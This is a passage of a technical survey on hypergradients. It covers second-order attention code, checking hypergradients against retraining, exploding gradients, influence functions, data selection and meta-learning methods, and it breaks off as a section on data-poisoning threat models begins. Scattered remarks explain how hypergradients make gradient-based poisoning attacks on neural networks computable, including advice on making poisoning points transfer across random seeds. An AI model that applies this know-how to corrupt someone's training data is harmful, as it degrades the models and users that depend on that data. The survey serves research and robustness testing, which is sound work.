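On an 80 GB A100 GPU, ordinary attention code ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens and the code from *GradMem* at 16,384, while FlashBoB reached 262,144. At 8,192 tokens, FlashBoB took 95 milliseconds, compared with 357 for the faster of the two *GradMem* versions. FlashBoB was up to 9.4 times as fast as FlashBack, an earlier program that avoids storing the matrix but has many threads competing to update the same outputs.

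These tests covered a single attention layer. The gains were smaller in complete models because the other layers also take time and memory. A full second-order step was 1.6 to 3.8 times as fast as with the best exact alternative that fitted in memory, and the longest possible sequence was two to eight times as long. For Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, a step at 4,096 tokens took 247 milliseconds instead of 653 and used 74% less memory.

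Givans and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small, an older language model, with an optimiser that computes a Hessian-vector product every ten steps. Training took 1.52 hours with FlashBoB and 3.30 hours with PyTorch's ordinary attention code. Much of this difference arose because the PyTorch version used the slower attention code even on steps that needed no second derivatives. When both versions used FlashAttention for ordinary gradients, FlashBoB was only 1.22 times as fast. The 1.22 figure is more relevant to REPLAY, because its reruns need only first derivatives and can already use FlashAttention.

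The same experiment suggests that 16-bit inputs can be accurate enough for second derivatives if the sums use 32-bit numbers, since the final losses were almost identical (3.666 and 3.667). But it involved separate Hessian-vector products, and errors could build up in a hypergradient that passes through thousands of steps.

None of the accelerated versions of PyTorch's built-in attention function supports a second backward pass, so developers have to install FlashBoB separately. When several attention heads share keys and values, as in many recent language models, FlashBoB works only with 16-bit inputs and does not support sliding windows, which limit attention to nearby tokens.

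FlashBoB uses reverse-over-reverse differentiation, whereas MixFlow-MG uses forward-over-reverse, which needs forward-mode rules for attention. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) provides a forward-mode rule for FlashAttention's forward pass. Developers would also need a forward-mode rule for the backward pass to combine MixFlow-MG with fused attention.

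## Checking whether the gradient can be trusted

A hypergradient can be wrong because of a programming error or a poor approximation. It can also be correct but predict V only for changes in the outer variables too small to be useful. Retraining the model with slightly altered outer variables detects both problems and usually distinguishes them.

### Comparing the hypergradient with retraining

The test extends the finite-difference check for a single Hessian-vector product to a whole training run:

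1. Fix all the randomness in training, including the starting parameters, the order of the data and any dropout.
2. Choose a random direction u of length 1 in the space of outer variables.
3. Train once with the outer variables at z + hu and once at z − hu, then divide the difference in V by 2h.
4. Compare this slope with the predicted slope, g·u, where g is the hypergradient.
5. Repeat with several values of h and a few other directions.

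In the one-weight model (a = 3, λ = 0.5, b = 1), the hypergradient for λ is −1.3333. Retraining gives the following slopes.

| Step size h | Slope from retraining | Difference from the hypergradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.8750 | 0.5417 |
| 0.1 | −1.3512 | 0.0179 |
| 0.01 | −1.3335 | 0.0002 |

Between the last two rows, h shrinks tenfold and the difference shrinks about a hundredfold, as is normal for a central difference. If the hypergradient is wrong, the difference stops shrinking. With damping of 0.5, for example, the computed value is −1.0, and its difference from the measured slope levels off at 0.333. As with a single product, h must not be too small, because at 10⁻⁷ rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can change the measured slope by several tenths.

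Real networks are noisier because GPUs may add numbers in a different order each time, so two supposedly identical runs can end with different values of V. It is worth running the unaltered training twice to measure this noise, then choosing h large enough that the change in V exceeds it.

With m outer variables, the slope along a random direction is typically √m times smaller than the slope along g, so the signal can be very weak when m is large. For the 1,075,200 pixel values in Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' CIFAR-10 attack, the factor is about 1,000. Testing along g gives a much clearer signal but can miss errors, because a hypergradient with some entries wrongly at zero would still pass.

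The retraining must also match the training that the hypergradient assumes. Unrolled differentiation requires a run with the same number of steps as were unrolled, and the implicit formula requires a fully trained model.

### Finding the cause of a mismatch

| Symptom | Likely cause | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| The hypergradient changes as training continues | Unfinished training | Train until ∇L is close to zero |
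| q keeps growing as the solver runs, or the solver finds a direction p with p·Hp below zero | Near-zero or negative curvature | Vary the damping |
| Hq is far from ∇V, and q settles down with more solver steps | Too few solver steps | Double the number of steps |
| The slopes agree at moderate h but scatter at small h | Low precision | Repeat in 64-bit arithmetic |

The first three causes affect implicit differentiation. An unrolled hypergradient doesn't need a converged model or a solver, so a mismatch in that case suggests a programming error, different random numbers or low precision.

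The first two causes are normal in neural networks. Liao and colleagues note that developers rarely train to an exact optimum because of the computation required, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that H is then singular or has negative eigenvalues. Conjugate gradient already computes p·Hp at every step, so checking its sign takes no extra work.

A small residual (the difference between Hq and ∇V) does not guarantee an accurate q. In the earlier two-parameter example, H has eigenvalues of 10 and 0.1. After 100 Neumann terms, the residual is 26% of the length of ∇V, but the hypergradient is 37% too small. The error in q along each eigenvector is the residual in that direction divided by the eigenvalue, so in flat directions, where eigenvalues are small, the error is much larger than the residual.

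In ReLU networks, there is one more possible cause: the curvature from units switching on and off, which automatic differentiation omits.

### Why exact hypergradients explode

The backward pass of unrolled differentiation multiplies p by I − ηH at every training step. Suppose a model has two parameters, the step size is 0.1, and the curvature is −1 along one parameter and 1 along the other. Each backward step multiplies the entries of p by 1.1 and 0.9. If p starts as (1, 1), after 100 steps it is about (13,800, 0.00003), so the result depends almost entirely on the first parameter.

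Curvature above 2/η also causes growth, because the factor is then below −1. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (*Gradients are Not All You Need*, 2021) trace exploding gradients more generally to step matrices with eigenvalues larger than 1 in magnitude. They describe these gradients as formally correct but not necessarily useful for optimisation.

One of their illustrations is a wide bowl with a small ripple. Apart from a constant, a version of it is

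0.1 sin(kx) + (x/10)².

With k = 100, the ripple's slope reaches 10, while the bowl's slope at x = 5 is only 0.1. The exact gradient there depends almost entirely on the ripple, which repeats every 0.06 units and is unrelated to where the bottom of the bowl is. In the retraining test, such a function passes at tiny h and fails at larger h. If noise hides the changes at tiny h, the function may fail at every h.

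Metz and colleagues found similar ripples in a meta-learning problem, where the outer variables were the weights of a small network that computes training updates. They fixed all randomness and plotted the loss along one direction. The curve was smooth for short training runs but had sharply curved regions for longer ones. They picked this case from ten candidates to show the instability, and many other directions were smooth.

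Averaging the loss over small random changes to the outer variables removed the ripples. Averaging exact gradients estimates the slope of the smoothed curve, but it can take a huge number of samples because the gradients' variance grows exponentially with training length in unstable regions. Estimating the slope from loss values alone avoids this problem but works poorly when there are many outer variables.

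Explosions also occur in language models. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, and computed a hypergradient entry, or score, for each 512-token block of training data. During the backward pass, p grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. At that rate, a number that starts at 1 exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point value after roughly 18,000 to 22,000 steps, and the run had 30,518. Of the scores, 44.7% were infinite or undefined.

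Clipping p whenever it became too large made every score finite but did not make them useful. Lee and colleagues removed random sets of blocks, retrained the model, and compared the predicted and measured changes in loss. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.22 with one random seed and 0.17 with another. Each seed had only 12 sets, and neither correlation differs significantly from zero.

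### Metasmoothness

Engstrom and colleagues also found that standard training often produced infinite hypergradients. To fix this, they changed the training procedure so that its result varies more steadily with the outer variables, a property they call metasmoothness.

Their basic measure is the rate at which the slope of V changes along a direction v. It requires three training runs, at z, z + hv and z + 2hv. The measure is the absolute difference between the slope over the first two runs and the slope over the last two, divided by h. A small value means a hypergradient computed at z remains a good guide some distance away. The measure uses no hypergradients, so an error in the differentiation code cannot affect it.

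The value is hard to interpret on its own and depends on the choice of V. For practical use, they therefore compare the trained parameters from the same three runs:

S = Σᵢ sᵢdᵢ / Σᵢ dᵢ.

Here sᵢ is 1 if parameter i moves in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, and −1 if it reverses. The weight dᵢ is the distance between parameter i's values in the first and third runs. S ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean smoother training.

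Suppose one parameter goes from 0 to 1 to 2.2 and another from 0 to 0.5 to −0.2. The first keeps its direction and has a weight of 2.2, while the second reverses and has a weight of 0.2, so S = (2.2 − 0.2)/2.4 ≈ 0.83. The second parameter shows a weakness of the measure, which gives little weight to a parameter that ends near its starting value, even if it moved far in between.

Engstrom and colleagues used S to compare versions of ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The outer variables were the pixels of 1,000 training images, and they measured S along a random direction. Three changes consistently improved it:

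- making the network wider
- placing batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, before the activation functions instead of after them
- scaling down the network's final outputs.

Batch size also mattered. The poisoning experiments used final outputs divided by 10 and average pooling in place of max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small region of an image.

The smooth version was slightly less accurate, reaching 92.4% on the test set compared with 92.8% for the corresponding standard version. Across all the versions, smoothness had no clear relationship with accuracy, though the most accurate versions were not always smooth. Higher S did predict how far gradient steps could raise the validation loss, which is better evidence for the measure than the smoother-looking loss plots.

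A smooth version of a learner is a different learner, so a robustness test on one does not establish how robust the other is. A later section reports how well poisoning points transfer between them.

### The dispute over influence functions

Influence functions are the most heavily tested use of hypergradients, because researchers can check them directly by removing training data and retraining. Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining for logistic regression, but researchers have since disagreed about whether influence functions work in deep networks.

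Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the accuracy of influence estimates depended heavily on the network and how it was trained. They first trained a network on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, keeping it small enough to compute the exact Hessian. With weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation fell to 0.51 even with damping. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Since these tests used the exact Hessian, a poor solver could not explain the failures.

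Larger networks gave mixed results. For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a network with 2,600 parameters but 0.22 for ResNet50. Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, the correlation for ResNet18 was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, correlations were below 0.15.

The ImageNet result is weak evidence about the estimates, because the measured effects were unreliable. Basu and colleagues measured them by removing one image and training for two more epochs. When they did the same training without removing anything, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, also examined the metrics and procedures used in such tests.

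Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that the estimates are accurate answers to a different question. They split the mismatch with retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The formula describes a small move from the trained parameters, whereas retraining from scratch may reach a different minimum.
- **Proximity.** Damping penalises moving away from the trained parameters.
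- **Non-convergence.** Retraining an unfinished model also changes it simply by training it for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The estimate extrapolates a slope.
- **Solver error.** The solver only approximates the inverse-Hessian-vector product.

In most of their neural networks, linearisation and solver error were at least ten times smaller than the other parts. Bae and colleagues therefore defined a new target that includes the first three effects, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of parameters w that minimises

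D(w) − εℓ(w) + ½δ‖w − wₛ‖².

D measures how far the predictions on the training data move from those of the trained model, ℓ is the loss on the removed example, ε is its weight in the training loss, and wₛ contains the trained parameters. When ε is zero, wₛ minimises the objective, even if training stopped early. The PBRF therefore describes how removing one example would change the model if its predictions and parameters otherwise stayed much the same.

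The table shows the rank correlation between influence estimates and each target on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from wₛ | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 examples, one at a time, so individual figures are imprecise, but the advantage of the PBRF is clear. Later work has adopted it, including *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), which judges its estimates against the PBRF instead of retraining. This is reasonable for finding mislabelled examples. However, tuning and robustness testing depend on how a model turns out after retraining, and the table shows that the estimates predict this poorly.

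#### Tests with exact hypergradients

Exact unrolled hypergradients can predict the results of retraining much better than existing methods. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) used REPLAY to differentiate a test example's loss with respect to the weight of every training example, with all randomness fixed so that only removing data could change the result. When random sets of 1% of the data were removed from the training of a smooth ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance.

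Much of the earlier failure therefore came from the approximations, at least when training is smooth. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that the unrolled derivative approaches the influence-function formula if training converges to a local minimum. A large gap between the two suggests that training has not converged or that the inverse Hessian is poorly approximated.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the ResNet-9 test with ten random seeds. The average correlation was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a fine-tuned 92-million-parameter language model, the correlation was above 0.99 in both cases.

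The main drawback is that every test example needs its own hypergradient. Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by calculating hypergradients for weighted combinations of test examples and estimating the individual ones from them. Using 50 combinations for 500 test images cut the number of hypergradients tenfold but lost most of the accuracy, with a correlation of only 0.34 at 1% removal.

Long training runs remain difficult. Lee and colleagues obtained useful scores by differentiating only 100 steps from a saved checkpoint. The median correlation with retraining was at least 0.86 in four such windows of a 152-million-parameter model, and at least 0.99 in three of them. For the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when a window was extended to 400 steps, although the batch size also changed.

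Even accurate scores applied only to the run that produced them. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks was almost uncorrelated with the old one (correlation at most 0.09). A tuner or attacker who cannot control the seed of the final run should therefore average hypergradients over several seeds and test the result on new seeds.

Patterns across types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were more than twice as common among both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training data overall. Their average score was near zero, but the scores estimate the effect of small changes, not of removing a whole category of data. When all the worked arithmetic examples were deleted, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletion.

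### Overfitting the outer objective

A hypergradient can pass every test above and still lead to a worse model, because V measures performance only on a limited validation set. In the one-weight model, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 fits λ to the validation datum and reduces V to 0, but it also raises the loss on a new datum of 2.5 from 0.125 to 1.125.

The risk of overfitting grows with the number of outer variables and shrinks with the amount of validation data. Engstrom and colleagues adjusted how often each of 270,679 examples appeared in a language model's fine-tuning data, using only a few samples from the target task to compute V. They saw signs of overfitting, as Pedregosa had when tuning regularisation strengths.

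The remedy is a third dataset, separate from both the training data and the data behind V. If V keeps improving while the loss on the third dataset gets worse, the outer variables are overfitting and the search should stop. Using the third dataset to decide when to stop makes the loss on it too optimistic, so the final figure should come from a fourth dataset. Engstrom and colleagues followed this approach when selecting data. They computed hypergradients on target samples, chose the step size and other settings on validation samples, and reported results on the benchmark's test data.

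The final test set must also be large enough to detect the differences that matter. Engstrom and colleagues tuned learning rates on CIFAR-10 using 90% of the official test images for V, and kept only 1,000 for the final comparison. At an accuracy of around 90%, sampling error alone is about one percentage point, so the test could not have detected a small difference between their schedule and the best one from a grid search.

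Overfitting to the validation set makes a poisoning attack look stronger than it is, because the attacker chose the poisoning points to raise the loss on those examples. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, therefore maximise the loss on a validation set and keep the test data out of the attack. They contrast this with a perfect-knowledge attack, in which the attacker also has the test data, and note that such access is often unrealistic. Robustness should be measured on data the attack never used, after retraining the model with new random seeds.

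## Tuning hyperparameters and meta-learning

Grid search becomes infeasible as the number of hyperparameters grows, whereas one hypergradient covers all of them and takes as much computation as a few training runs. Hypergradients are therefore most useful for tuning hundreds or millions of continuous hyperparameters. For one or two, grid search is simpler and easier to trust.

### A test on learning rates

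Engstrom and colleagues compared the two approaches on learning-rate schedules for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Their outer variables were the learning rates at evenly spaced points in training, with linear interpolation between them. The search began with a constant learning rate, a deliberately poor choice, and each step changed every outer variable by a fixed amount in the direction that lowered V. After 50 steps, the schedule performed as well as the best of more than 1,000 schedules from a grid search, averaged over five new random seeds. The grid varied the starting, peak and final learning rates and the time of the peak.

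The saving is smaller than it appears from those numbers, because each step of the hypergradient search takes as much computation as several training runs, and only the grid search's runs can be done in parallel. However, the grid contained only schedules with a shape that earlier research had found to work well, and the hypergradient search did not have that advantage.

Engstrom and colleagues advise against using their method to tune only a few hyperparameters, especially ones already tuned thoroughly by grid search. They suggest trying it on larger, less studied sets, such as a separate learning rate or weight decay for each layer of a language model. However, Lorraine and colleagues' language-model results showed that tuning more hyperparameters does not guarantee a larger gain.

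### Choosing training data

Training data offers far more outer variables than an optimiser's settings do. Engstrom and colleagues chose how many copies of each candidate example to include. They used continuous weights as a stand-in for these counts:

1. Train on the current selection. At one chosen step, add zᵢ times the loss of example i for every candidate, with every zᵢ set to zero.
2. Compute the hypergradient with respect to z. A negative entry means that a little more of that example would lower V.
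3. Pick a random fraction of the candidates. Add a copy of each one with a negative entry, and remove a copy of each one with a positive entry.
4. Repeat with the new selection.

The extra term is zero, so it does not alter training, but it provides a slope even for examples outside the current selection.

They tested this on the smallest of four scales of DataComp, a competition that fixes the training procedure for CLIP and lets entrants choose the data. The score is an average over 38 benchmarks. The hypergradient selection overtook the previous best entry, EcoDatum, within a few steps, and improved on it by about as much as EcoDatum had improved on randomly chosen data. V used spare examples from the benchmark tasks, so the result shows how well the method fits data to known targets, which is easier than finding data that is good for all tasks.

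The gains were smaller in instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow requests. Engstrom and colleagues selected data from four public collections to fine-tune Gemma-2B, separately for a reasoning benchmark (BBH) and a general-knowledge benchmark (MMLU). LESS is an earlier selection method.

| Training data | BBH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 35.2% | 41.2% |
| Selected by LESS | 35.2% | 41.8% |
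| Selected by hypergradients | 36.7% | 42.5% |

#### DataRater

*DataRater* (Calian, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that can score any piece of text, including new examples, whereas a separate count for each example provides no information about new ones. The outer variables are the network's 50 million parameters. Within each batch, the scores become weights that add up to 1, and a language model trains on the weighted examples. V is the loss on held-out text from the same dataset, so the network learns which texts help a model learn that dataset faster.

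MixFlow-MG made the second-order products practical to compute. Calian and colleagues differentiated through only two training steps at a time, after finding that up to eight gave very similar results. To stabilise the hypergradient, they averaged the updates from eight 400-million-parameter language models, and periodically restarted them so that the scores would suit different stages of training.

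They then discarded the lowest-scoring texts and trained new models on the rest. The best share to discard depended on how carefully others had already filtered the dataset: 75% for the Pile, 50% for a lightly filtered version of the web dataset C4, and 10% for C4 itself. These shares were the same for all four model sizes, from 50 million to one billion parameters. Filtering improved 73 of 84 results across the three datasets, four sizes and seven measures.

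For the billion-parameter models, filtering saved up to 46.6% of the computation needed to match a model trained on unfiltered data, after counting the time spent scoring. On C4, the average gain was small, and on some measures the model trained on filtered data never matched the baseline.

Training the DataRater took 58.4% as much computation as training one billion-parameter model. At the best-case saving, developers would recover that computation while training a second such model. The scores came from 400-million-parameter models and still worked for billion-parameter ones. This suggests that developers could train a rater on small models and use it for larger ones, but the tests did not go beyond one billion parameters.

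Many of the low-scoring texts were plainly poor, with garbled characters, scanning errors or long tables of numbers. Others were not in English, the language of over 97% of the Pile. The scores depend on the choice of V, so a developer who wants a multilingual model would need a different V.

### Learning a starting point

The form of meta-learning relevant to hypergradients tunes a model's initial parameters so that it can learn a new task in a few steps from a few examples. V is the loss on new examples from a task after this short training, averaged over many tasks.

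A standard illustration of meta-learning is fitting a sine wave of unknown height and phase to ten points. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) point out in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* that training one network on all the waves together is useless, because the waves average to zero and the network learns a flat line. A good initialisation also produces roughly a flat line, but its internal features let a few training steps turn that line into whichever wave the points come from.

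Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the best-known method, MAML. With a single training step of size η, the adapted parameters are

w₁ = z − η∇L(z),

where z is the starting point. If z moves by a small amount u, the training gradient changes by Hu, so w₁ moves by u − ηHu. By the chain rule, the hypergradient for one task is

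dV/dz = (I − ηH)∇V = ∇V − ηH∇V.

MAML adapts an initialisation z to each task with a gradient step on the training loss L, w₁ = z − α∇L(z). The gradient of the test loss V(w₁) with respect to z is then (I − αH)∇V, where H is the Hessian of L at z and ∇V is the gradient of V at w₁. Computing it requires the Hessian-vector product H∇V. This is the backward recursion of unrolled differentiation for a run of one step, and a longer run applies one factor of the form (I − αH) per step. MAML averages these gradients over a batch of tasks and uses the average to update z.

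### Dropping the Hessian-vector product

First-order MAML leaves out ηH∇V and uses ∇V alone. Finn and colleagues found that this made the network computation about 33% faster.

Suppose a task's training loss has a curvature of 1.5 along one parameter and 0.1 along another, the step size is 0.5, and ∇V is (1, 1). The hypergradient multiplies the components of ∇V by 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 and 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, which gives (0.25, 0.95). The factor of 0.25 means that the training step undoes three-quarters of any change to the starting point in the steep direction, so there is little to gain from adjusting it. First-order MAML omits both factors and uses (1, 1), which is 44% too long and points 30 degrees away from the true direction.

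More steps make the difference larger. After five steps, the true factors are about 0.001 and 0.77, while the first-order version treats both as 1. With a curvature of 3, a single step would overshoot the minimum. The true factor would be −0.5, so the first-order version would have the wrong sign.

These errors do not average out over tasks. For example, two tasks each have a single parameter w and the same step size of 0.5. One has the loss ½ × 1.5 × w² and the other has the loss ½ × 0.1 × (w − 1)². Each task uses the same loss for training and testing. The table shows where each method settles.

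| Method | Starting point | Total loss after one training step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on both tasks | 0.06 | 0.040 |
| First-order MAML | 0.20 | 0.031 |
| MAML | 0.49 | 0.023 |

The first-order version improves on ordinary training but ends with a loss one-third higher than MAML's, no matter how long it runs. *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) describes this bias as irreducible.

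#### Reptile

Nichol and colleagues' Reptile method is simpler still. It trains on one task for k steps, moves the starting point part of the way towards the trained parameters, and goes on to the next task. It does not need second derivatives or separate test examples.

With one step per task, Reptile is the same as ordinary training on all tasks. In the two-task example, it settles at 0.06 with one step, 0.09 with two and 0.29 with ten. As the number of steps grows, this value approaches 0.5, the midpoint between the two tasks' solutions. This agrees with Nichol and colleagues' informal argument that Reptile moves towards a point close to good solutions for every task.

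First-order methods capture part of the curvature because each training step changes the next gradient by roughly −ηH times the previous one, so later gradients already contain a Hessian-vector product. For small steps, the average updates of MAML, first-order MAML and Reptile all combine two directions. The first lowers the average loss before adaptation, and the second aligns the gradients of different batches from the same task, so that learning from one batch helps with the next. With k batches, the weight of the second direction relative to the first is 2(k − 1)η for MAML, (k − 1)η for first-order MAML and ½(k − 1)η for Reptile.

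The published accuracies show both small and large differences. In these tests, a network learns to recognise new classes of handwritten characters (Omniglot) or photographs (Mini-ImageNet) from one or five examples of each class.

| Test | MAML | First-order MAML | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 1 example | 48.70% | 48.07% | 49.97% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 classes, 5 examples | 63.11% | 63.15% | 65.99% |
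| Omniglot, 5 classes, 1 example | 98.7% | 98.3% | 97.7% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example | 95.8% | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples | 98.9% | 97.9% | 97.1% |

On Mini-ImageNet, MAML and its first-order version have the same accuracy within the margin of error. Finn and colleagues suggest that this is partly because ReLU networks are locally almost linear, so their second derivatives are close to zero. This can only be part of the explanation, because the loss has curvature even where the network is linear.

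On Omniglot with 20 classes and one example of each, first-order MAML makes two and a half times as many errors as full MAML. The first-order version used full MAML's hyperparameters, so tuning it separately might have narrowed the gap. The Reptile results are a weaker test of the effect of second derivatives, because Reptile used a different optimiser for the short training runs and more training examples per class.

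The accuracy of first-order MAML also depends on how the data is split. Nichol and colleagues found that it fell sharply when the last batch, which supplies ∇V, overlapped with the earlier ones, and that no choice of outer step size fixed this. Reptile was not sensitive to the overlap.

### Implicit MAML

MAML has difficulty with long training runs because it must store every step and because the influence of the starting point fades. In the example with curvatures of 1.5 and 0.1, even the larger factor falls to 0.006 after 100 steps. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, solve both problems by adding a penalty for moving away from the starting point. For each task, the model minimises

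L(w) + ½λ‖w − z‖².

The starting point now appears in the training loss, so the implicit formula applies. The penalty adds λI to the Hessian, and the mixed second-derivative matrix is −λI. The hypergradient is therefore

dV/dz = λ(H + λI)⁻¹∇V.

With λ = 0.5, the factors for curvatures of 1.5 and 0.1 are 0.5/2 = 0.25 and 0.5/0.6 = 0.83, and they do not depend on how long training lasts. Conjugate gradient computes the answer from Hessian-vector products, and the penalty makes this easier by reducing the condition number from 15 to 3.3.

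Like other implicit methods, this one stores no training steps but needs almost complete training on each task. Any optimiser will do, including one that software cannot differentiate, but λ must be large enough to outweigh any negative curvature. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that the error stays controlled when both training and the solver are approximate, and they report gains on few-shot image benchmarks. (Their printed objective for conjugate gradient lacks a factor of ½ and would yield half the hypergradient, though their algorithm listing is correct.)

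### Bilevel methods without second derivatives

First-order MAML can work because ∇V is still a reasonable guide when the outer variable is a starting point. In most tuning problems, z affects V only through training, so dropping every second derivative leaves a hypergradient of zero, as Sow, Ji and Liang (2022) point out in *On the Convergence Theory for Hessian-Free Bilevel Algorithms*. Replacing H with the identity discards less, because it keeps the mixed matrix. Several methods recover the missing information from first derivatives alone.

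Yang, Xiao and Ji (2023), in *Achieving O(ε^{-1.5}) Complexity in Hessian/Jacobian-free Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, approximate the products Hq and Mq by central differences of gradients. Each iteration of their algorithm, FdeHBO, takes one step on the model parameters, one on q and one on the outer variables. The algorithm limits the length of q to keep the finite differences accurate, but they remain sensitive to step size and rounding.

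Penalty methods such as F²SA train two copies of the model. The first minimises L, and the second minimises V + σL, where σ is large, so V pulls the second copy only slightly towards the validation data. The hypergradient is approximately ∂V/∂z plus σ times the difference in ∂L/∂z between the two copies (second minus first).

In the one-weight model from the first section (a = 3, λ = 0.5, b = 1), the first copy reaches a weight of 2. With σ = 10, the second reaches 1.9375, and the estimate for λ is 10 × ½(1.9375² − 2²) = −1.23. With σ = 100, the estimate is −1.32, closer to the exact value of −1.333. But a large σ magnifies noise. With σ = 100, an error of 0.001 in the difference becomes an error of 0.1 in the hypergradient.

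**Comparing training runs.** Sow and colleagues' PZOBO trains once with the outer variables at z and once with them shifted slightly in a random direction u. It divides the change in the trained parameters by the size of the shift to estimate their response along u. The dot product of this response with ∇V estimates how V changes along u through the trained parameters. PZOBO computes the direct dependence of V on z, ∂V/∂z, exactly.

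PZOBO was fast in a test on Mini-ImageNet with a 12-layer ResNet, where the outer variables were the weights of all layers except the last. It reached 67% accuracy in 2.0 hours, while MAML took 9.7 hours and ProtoNet, which classifies images by their similarity to examples, took 3.5. The outer variables in this problem also affect V directly, so PZOBO could compute much of the hypergradient exactly. When Sow and colleagues tuned regularisation for text classification, where the direct term is zero, PZOBO was only slightly better than a method that estimates the whole hypergradient from values of V. The noise in PZOBO's estimate also grows with the number of outer variables.

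#### What theory says about the cost

In theory, the benefit of second derivatives depends largely on noise. *Second-Order Bilevel Optimization with Accelerated Convergence Rates* (2026) finds that, without noise, the best first-order methods nearly match the convergence rates of earlier second-order methods, whose advantage it calls "rather limited". It proposes faster second-order methods, one of which saves computation by reusing old Hessians. *SGHA* (2026) notes that, without additional assumptions, no first-order method is known to need fewer gradients as the target accuracy rises.

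With random batches, standard stochastic methods that use Hessian-vector products need a number of samples proportional to ε⁻⁴, where ε is the size to which the search must reduce the hypergradient. *Closing the Accuracy Gap in Stochastic First-Order Bilevel Optimization* (2026) gives ε⁻⁷ for the first-order method F²SA and ε⁻⁶ for a later refinement, and cites a proof that no method with ordinary noisy gradients can improve on ε⁻⁶. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as many samples with the refined method, compared with 16 times as many with Hessian-vector products.

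FdeHBO needs only ε⁻³ on the same scale. Its guarantee relies on stronger noise assumptions, as *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2026) points out, so the lower bound does not apply to it. All these results assume a strongly convex training loss and ignore constant factors. They are a reason to expect trouble from small batches, but they do not predict running times for deep networks.

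### Recent comparisons

Studies from 2026 still find cases where the versions that need less computation perform worse. *Meta-Learning for Data-Efficient Plant Growth Estimation via Vision Transformers and Fuzzy Clustering* compares methods on measurements of cucumber and lettuce plants. MAML did better than Reptile with all 20 random seeds on both crops. The paper attributes this to second-order optimisation, but MAML and Reptile also differ in other ways, so a comparison with first-order MAML would have been more direct.

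Adding outer variables does not always improve results. In the same study, Meta-SGD, which tunes a separate step size for every parameter along with the starting point, was no better than MAML on cucumber and significantly worse on lettuce.

Neural fields are a clearer case. A neural field is a network that takes a position in an image or a 3D shape and returns the value there, such as a colour. All images share the network's weights, and each image has its own short code. A few gradient steps on the code fit the network to a new image. The shared weights are the outer variables.

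van Herten, Ben Haddou and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Encoders*, split the hypergradient for this problem into two parts. One describes how the weights turn a finished code into an image. The other describes how the weights influence the steps that produce the code. Every code starts from values that do not depend on the weights, so their influence on it comes entirely from second derivatives, and a first-order method loses the second part completely. According to van Herten and colleagues, first-order versions typically reconstruct images substantially less well.

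Dropping the second derivatives does more harm when the two levels have different objectives. Van Herten and colleagues also train neural fields for segmentation, which labels the regions of an image. The steps on the code optimise only the reconstruction of the image, because a new image comes without labels. The labels appear in V, and they influence how the code forms only through the second derivatives.

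Data cleaning gives similar evidence, since KFAC was more accurate than the identity on all three of Liao and colleagues' text datasets. Direct comparisons are harder to find for data selection at larger scale. Calian and colleagues used exact second-order products, while SEAL, which ranks fine-tuning data for safety, used a penalty method. The two had different goals, so their results do not show which approach selects better data.

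## Why poisoning attacks become computable

Until 2017, gradient-based poisoning attacks worked only on models with convex training losses. Unrolled differentiation extended them to neural networks, and reverse accumulation made it practical to optimise hundreds of thousands of pixel values at once.

### The threat model

A robustness figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about the attacker. Muñoz-González and colleagues group these assumptions under three headings.

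The attacker's goal defines which inputs the model should get wrong, and whether any wrong answer will do or only a particular one. For example, making a classifier classify eights as threes targets specific inputs and a specific wrong answer.

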